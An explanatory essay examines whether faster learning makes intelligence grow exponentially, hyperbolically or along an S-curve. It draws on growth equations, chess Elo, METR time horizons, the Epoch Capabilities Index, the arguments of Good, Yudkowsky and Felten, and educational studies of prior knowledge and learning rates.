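# Does faster learning produce exponential or S-shaped growth in intelligence, and what limits it?

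## Intelligence, learning speed and how growth is measured

People, scientific fields and machines can all use some of what they know to learn more. Researchers in artificial intelligence and economics disagree about what happens as this process repeats. Some think faster learning produces knowledge that speeds up learning again, so intelligence grows exponentially or even faster. Others think growth starts this way but flattens into an S-curve as observations, resources or attention run short. If a machine starts learning twice as fast, it might become twice as capable, become vastly more capable, or reach the same limit in half the time. The answer depends on how learning works and what limits it, but also on what people mean by intelligence and the scale they use to measure it.

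### What "learning faster" can mean

A courier who has just moved to a large city has to learn its streets and shortcuts. The ones she knows are her stock of knowledge. Her learning speed is the amount of usable knowledge she gains per unit of time, say ten streets a week. Her sample efficiency is how much she learns from each observation, such as whether she remembers a route after one trip or needs five. The reach of her conclusions is how far she can infer correctly beyond what she has seen or been told. Once she notices that odd house numbers are on the north side of the street and that avenue numbers rise with distance from the river, she can find addresses in districts she has never visited.

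One of these quantities can be high while another is low. A courier with poor sample efficiency may still learn quickly if she makes forty trips a day, because learning speed also depends on how much experience the learner gets and how fast she processes it (for a machine, on computing speed). A veteran may have a large stock of knowledge but add almost nothing to it. Someone who memorises a thousand streets without noticing the numbering rule knows a lot but can infer very little from it.

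Doubling the courier's learning speed from ten streets a week to 20 lets her learn a city of 1,000 streets in 50 weeks instead of 100. At week 25 she knows 500 streets instead of 250, but by week 100 she would know the whole city at either speed. If each street she knows serves as a landmark for the next one, the early gain in speed compounds by producing further gains, and her lead grows by more than the doubling alone would explain, at least until the streets run out. If the early lead also helps her find the numbering rule, her knowledge may extend to other cities with the same plan, raising the limit on what she can know.

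### Skill, or efficiency in acquiring skill

Most tests of AI systems measure what a system can do. A benchmark is a set of tasks, and the score is the fraction the system solves. By this measure, a system is more intelligent if it can perform a wider range of tasks, or harder ones.

In the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence differently, as efficiency in acquiring skills on unknown tasks. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzle benchmark that Chollet introduced in the same paper, restates the definition in its *ARC-AGI Series* as how quickly you can learn new skills. Chollet's formal version accounts for the scope of the tasks, how hard it is to generalise to them, the learner's priors (what it knew before it began) and its experience. High skill is weak evidence of a system's intelligence if its builders put the skill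 in by hand, or if the system needed an immense amount of practice to reach it. For example, two couriers who both know 1,000 streets would score the same on a test of streets, even if one learned them in three months and the other in three years. Chollet's definition ranks the faster learner higher, unless she had grown up in a city with the same layout.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. The choice of definition can determine whether a system counts as growing more intelligent. If intelligence means the range of tasks a system can perform, one that keeps reading at a constant efficiency grows more intelligent every day. Under Chollet's definition, its intelligence stays the same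 until something, perhaps the knowledge itself, makes it a better learner.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The debate about machines goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the idea, makes explicit what Good left implicit, which is that the process repeats, with each machine building a successor that is even better at designing machines.

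Good's premises imply that intelligence would keep increasing, but not how large each step would be or how long it would take. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if self-improvement has to wait for a scarce input. They also say that writers use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Forethought applies it even where humans still do almost all the work, while others reserve it for full automation. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up progress even if outside inputs such as human labour or training compute don't grow. They use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is a much stricter meaning than Good's.

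### Four shapes of growth

Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount in every period, and exponential when it gains the same percentage. In hyperbolic growth the percentage itself keeps rising, fast enough that the quantity would become infinite at a finite date. An S-shaped or logistic curve starts out almost exponentially, but after its inflection point the gains per period shrink and the curve levels off towards a ceiling. The table shows four imaginary quantities that all start at 100 and reach 200 in year 4.

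| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped (ceiling 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 141 | 133 | 146 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | 250 | 283 | 400 | 254 |
| 7 | 275 | 336 | 800 | 278 |
| 8 | 300 | 400 | no finite value | 300 |
| 12 | 400 | 800 | – | 360 |
| 16 | 500 | 1,600 | – | 386 |

In year 2 the highest and lowest figures are only 17 apart, so slightly noisy measurements could not distinguish the curves. After that, the hyperbola grows much faster than the others. Its first doubling takes four years, the next two years and the next one year, and because the times keep halving, infinitely many doublings fit in before year 8. Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. Those who use such a curve claim that it fits a substantial part of the growth, and they expect the pattern to change before the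 curve reaches infinity.

Slowing growth doesn't necessarily mean that a ceiling is near, or that one exists. Suppose a quantity gains 25 in its first year and 12.5 in its second. Those two gains fit at least two patterns. If each gain is 25 divided by the number of the year, the third is 8.3, and the total eventually passes any level despite diminishing returns. If the gains halve each year, the third is 6.25, and the total never exceeds 50.

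A change of speed is also different from a change of shape. Forethought considers a case in which AI research follows its old path ten times faster. Society would go through a decade of progress every year and find it hard to keep up, but the curve would keep its shape. Likewise, the S-curve in the table, run at double speed, would reach 300 in year 4 and then approach the same limit of 400.

### Why the shape depends on the scale

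Chess shows how slippery the word "exponential" can be. Players and programs carry Elo ratings, and a rating, as Forethought explains, is the logarithm of a more basic quantity. The underlying statistical model gives each player a strength, such that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. With the usual constants, an extra 120 Elo points or so doubles the odds. Imagine a program that gains 120 points a year and plays an opponent of fixed strength who starts out 360 points ahead. Leaving draws aside, its record looks like this:

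| Year | Elo lead over opponent | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −360 | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| 1 | −240 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 2 | −120 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | +120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 5 | +240 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 6 | +360 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially, and the chance of winning follows an S-curve that bends in year 3. Real chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo. Forethought notes that papers have contrasted this with faster progress elsewhere, when they could equally have reported exponential growth in the odds.

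The same thing happens when someone replaces a quantity with its logarithm, which in effect counts doublings. The exponential column of the earlier table becomes a straight line when counted in doublings, with one by year 4, two by year 8 and three by year 12. The linear column reaches its first doubling in year 4, its second in year 12 and its third only in year 28, so steady progress now looks like it is slowing down. A claim that intelligence grows exponentially is therefore incomplete without a stated scale. Forethought observes that researchers seldom discuss which scale is the natural one, and that the question may have no correct answer.

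Switching between a measure and its logarithm cannot create or remove an explosion to infinity at a finite date, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Some other changes of scale can do so. If a machine's average time between failures goes to infinity on some date, its reliability, measured as the percentage of correct answers, reaches 100% on that date, which is neither impossible nor especially strange. Forethought compares this to a singularity in physics that is an artefact of the coordinates.

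### The time horizon

Two measures of general AI capability recur in this debate, and they use different kinds of scale. The first, the time horizon, comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR assembles over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length; for some, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. An AI agent, meaning a model with software that gives it tools, then makes six independent attempts at each task.

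Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR then fits a logistic curve to this decline, using the logarithm of the time they take humans, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This S-shaped curve describes one model across many tasks and is unrelated to whether progress over the years is S-shaped. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. Because that curve has only two parameters, METR (2026) cautions that the 80% figure is not a fully independent estimate.

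The result is a duration, with a true zero and no upper end, so one model's horizon can be twice another's, though it is less clear what that means in practice. The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, who needs longer than a colleague familiar with the code. METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double automation, partly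 because an agent that needs fewer interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways.

Since May 2026 METR has also marked time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. As models solve more of the suite, the results depend more on choices in the analysis. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and had a smaller effect on older ones.

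### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It addresses a different problem: single benchmarks saturate within months or years, so no one of them can follow progress for long. Epoch AI combines many, using a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

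expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

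The equation makes the ECI closely resemble Elo, with benchmarks in place of opponents. On a given benchmark, a fixed gain in C multiplies the odds of success (the expected score divided by its shortfall from 100%) by a fixed factor. Ten points multiply those odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, because shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves the fit unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage growth in the index is therefore meaningless, and an ECI of 150 is not "15% more" than 130 in any useful sense. Differences in points are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper slope over time indicates faster progress.

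The ECI is related to METR's time horizon much as Elo is related to odds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and compared their capability scores (C) with METR's horizons. The best fit was time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. On their unscaled version of the index, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap of 1.05 that corresponds to a horizon about 48 times as long. Epoch AI's rule of thumb from the launch of the index is that five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Linear growth in the ECI therefore means exponential growth in the time horizon as long as the relation holds, but the relation is empirical and newer models could break it.

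A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks, which would inflate the index.

Both measures test what a model can do after training, not how fast it learned, so a model that needed ten times as much data to reach the same scores would be rated the same. Forethought similarly points out that even an infinite time horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the suite, and that the system might still lack sample efficiency or the ability to keep learning.

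## The argument that faster learning compounds

The case for compounding depends on what the time horizon and the ECI leave out, which is how quickly a learner adds to what it knows and whether the added knowledge makes it quicker. Good made the argument for machines that design machines. A version that also covers people and scientific fields needs four premises:

1. Knowledge raises learning speed.
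2. Greater learning speed adds to the stock of knowledge sooner.
3. The knowledge gained per year is at least proportional to the stock already held.
4. No other input runs short.

If all four hold, knowledge grows exponentially or faster.

If a learner's speed stays constant, its knowledge grows linearly, however fast it learns. For example, if the courier learns ten streets a week no matter how many she already knows, doubling her speed only makes the line steeper. The argument that faster learning compounds therefore depends on experiments that test whether knowing more makes learning faster.

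The second premise requires knowledge to last, although it looks true by definition because learning speed means usable knowledge gained per unit of time. If the courier learns ten streets each week and forgets 2% of those she knows, her total stops growing at 500, when she forgets as many streets as she learns. If she learns twice as fast, her total stops growing at 1,000.

If the yearly gain in knowledge rises less than proportionally with the existing stock, knowledge still accumulates faster every year, but not exponentially, because the percentage gained keeps falling. If another input runs short, growth compounds only until that input becomes the bottleneck. A courier who could learn 50 new streets a week will learn at most 30 if her deliveries take her down only 30 new ones.

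### The growth equation

Economists who model AI research usually express the link between knowledge and learning speed in one equation, which Forethought takes as its starting point:

dK/dt = cK^r

Here K is the stock of knowledge, dK/dt is the learning speed and c is a constant. The growth exponent r determines how strongly learning speed responds to the stock. Doubling the stock leaves the speed unchanged when r is 0, multiplies it by 1.41 when r is 0.5, doubles it when r is 1, and multiplies it by 2.83 when r is 1.5. The third premise is that r is at least 1.

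If K starts at 1 and c is 1 per year, the solution is K = e^t when r is 1, and K = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)) otherwise.

| r | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | linear |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 12.25 | 36 | quadratic |
| 1 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 148 | 22,026 | exponential |
| 1.5 | 4 | no finite value | – | – | hyperbolic |

At r = 0.5 there is no ceiling, and learning speed rises from 1 unit a year to 3.5 by year 5. But the first doubling takes about ten months, and the doubling from 100 to 200 takes more than eight years. At r = 1 every doubling takes a little over eight months. At r = 1.5 the first doubling takes seven months, and the doubling from 100 to 200 takes three weeks.

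A one-off speed-up changes c but not r, so the curve keeps its shape. If c doubles, each learner in the table has in year 5 what it would otherwise have had in year 10, so the linear learner has 11 instead of 6 and the exponential one has 22,026 instead of 148. The hyperbolic learner diverges in year 1 instead of year 2. Giving a learner a faster processor once is an example of such a speed-up. If the learner instead uses what it knows to design a faster processor, and uses that processor to design the next, its speed depends on its knowledge, and r measures how strongly.

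Growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge. In year 5, the stock is 132 with r = 0.99 and 169 with r = 1.01, both within 15% of the exponential figure of 148. But with r = 1.01 the stock becomes infinite in year 100, while with r = 0.99 it never does. Learning speed also need not follow a power law. Forethought shows that if it is proportional to K log K, the stock outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every date.

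One reason to expect gains in proportion to the level already reached is that many improvements multiply. Fifty tricks that each make a learner 10% faster than it was before make it about 117 times as fast, while fifty that each add 10% of its original speed make it only six times as fast. But people who found multiplying tricks at a constant pace would also produce exponential growth, even if the faster learner did nothing to help them. Past exponential growth is therefore weak evidence of a feedback loop.

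### From knowledge to reach

Even if knowledge grows exponentially, the reach of a learner's conclusions may not. In the exponential case from the table, if reach is the natural logarithm of knowledge, it grows linearly, from 5 in year 5 to 10 in year 10. If reach is the square root of knowledge, it grows exponentially, from about 12 to 148 over the same years. Any other fixed positive power of knowledge also grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on the power.

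Forecasting is a plausible example of logarithmic growth. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements, because small errors grow with time, as they do in weather models. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, each tenfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurements extends the forecast by only about 3.3 days.

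Other knowledge reaches further, like the courier's house-numbering rule. If conclusions come from pairing facts, the number of possible pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of facts, though someone still has to find the useful pairs. Reach probably follows different laws in different subjects, so a learner could become vastly better at mathematics while becoming able to forecast the weather only a few days further ahead.

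In a 2018 series of posts for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the computer scientist Edward Felten notes that computing power grew by about 60% a year for several decades, roughly a ten-billion-fold increase, without fundamentally changing human existence. In his view, each doubling produced only a modest improvement in what people care about, such as health. He doesn't measure that improvement, so the example supports diminishing returns in general better than it supports a logarithm in particular. He also points out that exponential growth can be slow, as with savings at 1% interest, which take about 70 years to double.

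In these examples the logarithm comes after the loop, so it limits what knowledge achieves but not how fast knowledge grows. If learning speed depends on reach, the logarithm is part of the loop and also slows the growth of knowledge.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) takes as his central question how much a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He calls this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment. The investment can go into faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms, and he expects algorithms to matter most.

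He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons cause fissions, which release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because it depended on the small share of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on the delay in each round as well as on how much each round produces.

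Yudkowsky describes three outcomes for machine intelligence. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, a view he tentatively attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. If k is well above 1 and delays are short, the result is an explosion, the outcome he expects. In the fizzle, a machine that invests work w gains log(w). If w is 1,000, the first gain is 6.908, reinvesting it raises the gain only to 6.915, and all later rounds together add less than 0.0001.

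This sum treats the thousand units of work as a single investment. But a machine can keep working with the same knowledge year after year, whereas a neutron is used up when it causes a fission. This is why the process stops when k is below 1, but growth continues forever, at a falling percentage rate, when r is between 0 and 1.

To find out which returns are realistic, Yudkowsky compares several historical processes:

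| Process | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed chess program on faster computers | exponentially more computing power | linear gains in search depth and Elo |
| Chip-making at Intel | exponentially more money and research hours | computing power that grew exponentially, at a faster rate |
| World economy | exponentially growing investment | exponentially growing output, faster than population |
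| Science | exponentially more papers, doubling about every 27 years | roughly constant progress per year, in his judgement |
| Evolution of human ancestors | similar stretches of evolutionary time | steady or slightly accelerating gains in cognition |

He concludes that no single law covers all of these and that each is evidence about a different kind of investment. He then asks what would happen if the output of such a process fed back into the workers.

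His simplest example is Moore's Law. Suppose human engineers, thinking at a constant speed, double computing speed every 18 months. If the engineers ran on the computers, the first doubling would still take 18 months, but the next would take nine and the one after that four and a half, so all the doublings together would take no more than 36 months. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out similar shrinking cycles in 1985. The growth in computing speed per year of engineers' thinking is proportional to current computing speed, and so is the number of years of thinking the engineers do in each calendar year. Multiplying the two gives r = 2 in the growth equation.

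Yudkowsky does not believe the 36-month figure and no longer expects Moore's Law to matter much. He uses the example only to argue that if the difficulty of improving chips rose fast enough to prevent an explosion with computer-based researchers, human engineers should have achieved less than exponential growth, but their growth was exponential.

That inference would be sound if the research effort had been constant. But Intel kept spending more, so some of the exponential growth came from the growing input. Forethought uses an equation from the economist Charles Jones (1995) that separates the two effects:

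dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and it is lower when they duplicate work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research and A is its computational efficiency, research labour equals computing power multiplied by A, so A enters the equation a second time. With computing power fixed, r = 1 + λ − β, and growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β.

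We can estimate whether λ or β is greater from records of human research. If technology and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies that λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. So λ exceeds β exactly when technology has grown faster than research effort. On Yudkowsky's account of Intel, chips meet this condition. If computing power grew twice as fast as research effort and λ were 1, β would be 0.5 and r would be 1.5, which is well short of 2 but still gives explosive growth. Science as a whole does not meet the condition on Yudkowsky's estimate, because exponentially more papers have brought roughly constant progress.

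Yudkowsky suspects that science has slowed because of human institutions. Scientists can't copy what they know into one another's heads, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so doubling the number of people on a project doesn't halve the time it takes. A single mind that thinks twice as fast avoids most of that loss. This is a reason to expect a higher λ for faster AI researchers than for larger human teams. Avoiding that loss doesn't help if science has slowed because the remaining problems are harder, since that would raise β for machines too. Yudkowsky admits that the sociology of science is not his field, and his figures can't separate the two explanations.

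Faster thinking also makes other inputs scarce. Yudkowsky grants that astronomers who thought twice as fast might make no faster progress, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. Mathematics has no such bottleneck, and most laboratories close at night, which suggests that instruments do not yet limit their work. But if researchers thought a thousand times faster, instruments could soon become the limiting factor. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to work on faster instruments when that happens, and accepts that building them takes longer than rewriting an algorithm.

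### The evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky's evidence about better minds, as opposed to better chips, comes mainly from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly 20% of the body's energy. Brains grew as they became more efficient, which suggests that the improvements made additional brain tissue more valuable. If the benefits of extra thinking had diminished quickly, more efficient brains could have done the same work at a smaller size. The fossil record also doesn't suggest that each improvement took ten times as long as the last.

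One objection is that competition among early humans increasingly favoured intelligence, so selection for each later gain may have been stronger. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably was, but argues that stronger selection can't conceal steeply falling returns. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population of N, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With a 3% advantage and 100,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the time 768 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance is 0.6% and the time nearly 7,700 generations. If each step had brought a much smaller benefit than the last, the evolution of intelligence would have stalled.

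Another objection is that humans may owe their advantage over chimpanzees largely to speech and writing, which let knowledge accumulate across people and generations. Acquiring these abilities might bring a huge gain only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely begun to share knowledge, since AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another. He also considers the possibility that the first 1% of such sharing brings more benefit than the remaining 99%, and concedes that growth records alone can hardly settle the question.

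Both replies make it less likely that returns fall sharply just above the human level. They don't show that r is at least 1 for a machine that redesigns itself, because early humans did not design their own brains. Natural selection improved those brains, and the fossil record shows how they responded to selection. Yudkowsky must also assume that a machine could replace selection with its own, more efficient engineering, and he says that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that lack sufficient support. The step from evolution to self-design is open to that criticism.

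### Felten's logarithm

Felten argues that machine design could have diminishing returns that would prevent an intelligence explosion. The Elo ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, even though computing capacity and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. If machine design works the same way, so that a machine's intelligence I improves at a rate proportional to log(I), then intelligence at time T grows roughly like T log(T), which is barely faster than linear.

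For example, if the logarithm is natural, I starts at 10 and the constant is 1 per year, the machine improves by 2.3 units a year at the start, 4.6 when it reaches 100 and 6.9 when it reaches 1,000. A hundredfold rise in intelligence only triples its rate of improvement. The machine reaches 100 after about 24 years and 1,000 after about 171. Without feedback, at a constant 2.3 units a year, it would take about 430 years to reach 1,000, so the feedback speeds up growth but doesn't make it explosive.

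Felten finds it very plausible that machine design resembles chess in this respect, based on his study of how much extra computing power different problems demand, but he doesn't claim to know it. He places the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion, which is a fair answer to Good, who thought one would "unquestionably" follow.

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten also makes the more general but less secure claim that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially over time. Forethought cites a counterexample from the economist Michael Kremer (1993), who found that the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in proportion to the population's size over most of the past million years. This hyperbolic growth was faster than exponential, but it doesn't show that AI will grow the same way.

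CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports that some readers also objected to Felten's chess chart, arguing that linear gains in Elo are really exponential gains in quality. The objection is correct about the ratings, because Elo is a logarithmic scale, and it affects Felten's equation too. Suppose I is a logarithmic rating of an underlying quantity J, so that J = e^I. If I improves at a rate of log(I), it grows barely faster than linearly, but J improves at a rate of J log(log J), which is slightly faster than exponential.

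Intelligence does not reach infinity at a finite date on either scale, so that part of Felten's conclusion holds. To support his claim that growth would be nearly linear, he would need a reason to prefer one scale, and CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* acknowledges that putting numbers on intelligence is "fraught with complexity". A more useful measure would be the time a machine takes to finish a fixed design job, such as producing a successor that runs the same programs at half the cost. If each successor finishes the next such job sooner, the process is accelerating, regardless of the ratings.

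Felten's chess chart also doesn't show how much work it took to find better algorithms. He counts them as an exponentially growing input, but a self-improving machine has to find them itself. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, while running at less than a quarter of Deep Blue's computing speed. Chess enthusiasts achieved such gains with far less effort than Intel put into its chips. If good algorithms take little work to find, a machine might make rapid progress even though each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed number of Elo points.

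Felten's equation also has no term for the number of machines. Suppose there are M machines, each producing A units of output a year, and part of the output pays for more machines. If A never changes, the number of machines grows by the same percentage each year, which is exponential growth without any learning. If research raises A, that percentage rises.

Felten's logarithm doesn't prevent this. Suppose research raises A each year by only the logarithm of total output. Because the machines multiply, total output grows at least exponentially, so its logarithm grows at least linearly, and A grows faster and faster. In the long run A grows exponentially, while M grows as a double exponential, meaning that its exponent also grows exponentially. If A instead rises each year by the square root of total output, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Returns that would rule out an explosion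 with a fixed set of machines can therefore permit one when the machines multiply.

This model depends heavily on no other input running short. AI systems and robots would have to do all the work of building and running the machines, and the supply of materials, energy and factories would have to keep up. Because new factories take time to build, this kind of acceleration would probably take years, whereas a machine that rewrote its own software might need only weeks. If construction time can't fall towards zero, neither version of the model can reach infinity, although growth could still be faster than exponential until materials or energy ran short.

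## Whether knowing more makes learning faster

The compounding argument assumes that knowing more makes learning faster. Psychologists have tested this for decades, mostly on schoolchildren and students, and AI developers collect similar data when they plot how a model improves during training.

Prior knowledge can make learning faster or slower. A courier who knows the main avenues can connect each new side street to one of them, while a newcomer has to memorize each street separately. But children who have mastered whole numbers may struggle with fractions, which look similar but behave differently, and an experienced problem-solver may keep using a familiar method and miss a better one. In *Domain-Specific Prior Knowledge and Learning*, Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021) describe several helpful and several harmful effects, and know of no theory that predicts which will outweigh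 the other.

### Prior knowledge and later gains

A meta-analysis pooled 493 studies with 126,050 participants, whose average age was about 11. In the typical study, about a year passed between the first test and the last. Prior knowledge correlated at 0.53 with later knowledge, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

Simonsmeier and colleagues say many researchers had misinterpreted such figures as proof that knowledge helps people learn. If every student learned exactly 20 new facts, or if nobody learned anything, those who started ahead would still be ahead at the end, and the correlation would be perfect. Testing whether knowing more makes learning faster requires the gain between the two tests, which only a minority of the studies reported. In the 69 that allowed the calculation, prior knowledge had an average correlation of −0.059 with the gain (95% confidence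 interval −0.150 to 0.034), which is indistinguishable from zero.

The correlations between prior knowledge and gains varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one classroom. While 37% were within 0.1 of zero, 6% were above 0.5 or below −0.5. Simonsmeier and colleagues expect correlations in future studies to fall between −0.69 and 0.62. When the teaching included written material, students who knew more at the start gained more (a correlation of 0.22). Without written material, the correlation was −0.19, which was not statistically different from zero. Knowing more at the start was also a greater advantage when the teaching was more demanding.

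These figures depend on how researchers measure a gain. The −0.059 correlation is based on normalised gains, which divide the points a student gained by the points that were still available. A student who goes from 0% to 50% and one who goes from 80% to 90% both have a normalised gain of 50%. With raw points, the average correlation was −0.263, partly because students who start near the maximum score have little room to improve.

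Prior knowledge can correlate positively with raw gains only if the spread of scores grows enough between the first and last tests. If first and last scores correlate at 0.53, the spread must grow by almost 90%. A maximum mark often prevents that much growth, so a test that has one could miss a moderate compounding effect.

None of the studies that measured gains assigned prior knowledge at random. Nine randomised trials taught some participants relevant material beforehand, for between five minutes and three hours, and this raised their later knowledge (a correlation of 0.39). But the trials compared final scores, so the advantage may be the head start itself rather than faster learning afterwards. Brod (2021) responds to the meta-analysis in *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning* by asking when prior knowledge helps, which seems the right question given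 how much the results vary.

### Improvement per attempt

Two tests a year apart can't show how a student got from one to the other. Online courses record every answer. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, used 1.3 million such records from 27 datasets, which covered nearly 7,000 learners in mathematics, science and language courses from elementary school to college. They fitted a straight line to each student's progress on each skill:

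log-odds of a correct answer = starting knowledge + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

The lower half of students started at about 55% correct and the upper half at about 75%, yet both learned at nearly the same rate, gaining about 0.1 log-odds per attempt, or 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of success, much like an Elo rating.

A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy on a typical skill, while one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. When students were compared by learning rate instead, those at the 25th percentile needed about 8 attempts and those at the 75th about 7. If everyone learns at nearly the same rate, knowing more at the start can't make much difference to that rate.

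As with chess ratings, whether a gap shrinks depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose two students start at 55% and 75% accuracy and both gain 0.1 log-odds per attempt. After ten attempts they are at 77% and 89%. The gap in accuracy has shrunk from 20 points to 12, so a teacher who looks at accuracy would say the weaker student is catching up. But the stronger student's odds of success are still about two and a half times the weaker student's, and the difference between their odds has grown.

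*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) tested the premise more directly. The researchers followed 183 students at four community colleges through a semester of general chemistry, and repeated the analysis the next semester with 279 students at seven colleges. Three instructors rated how much mathematics each chemistry skill required. Students with weaker mathematics started further behind on the mathematical topics, but learning rates were nearly the same whatever the students' preparation. The software gave hints and feedback as students worked, including help with the mathematics, and the researchers think this probably had a strong influence on learning rates. The result may hold only where good help is available.

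Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, report robust support for the 2023 finding in a sample of more than 15,000 students who used the MATHia tutoring system. But there are two serious objections to the way these studies measure learning.

In the blog post *Critique of Paper*, Skycak argues that the method does not count what students learn from the lesson before the exercises. If a knowledgeable student understands most of the lesson and a less knowledgeable one very little, the method treats the difference as starting knowledge. It could then miss faster learning where background knowledge should help most.

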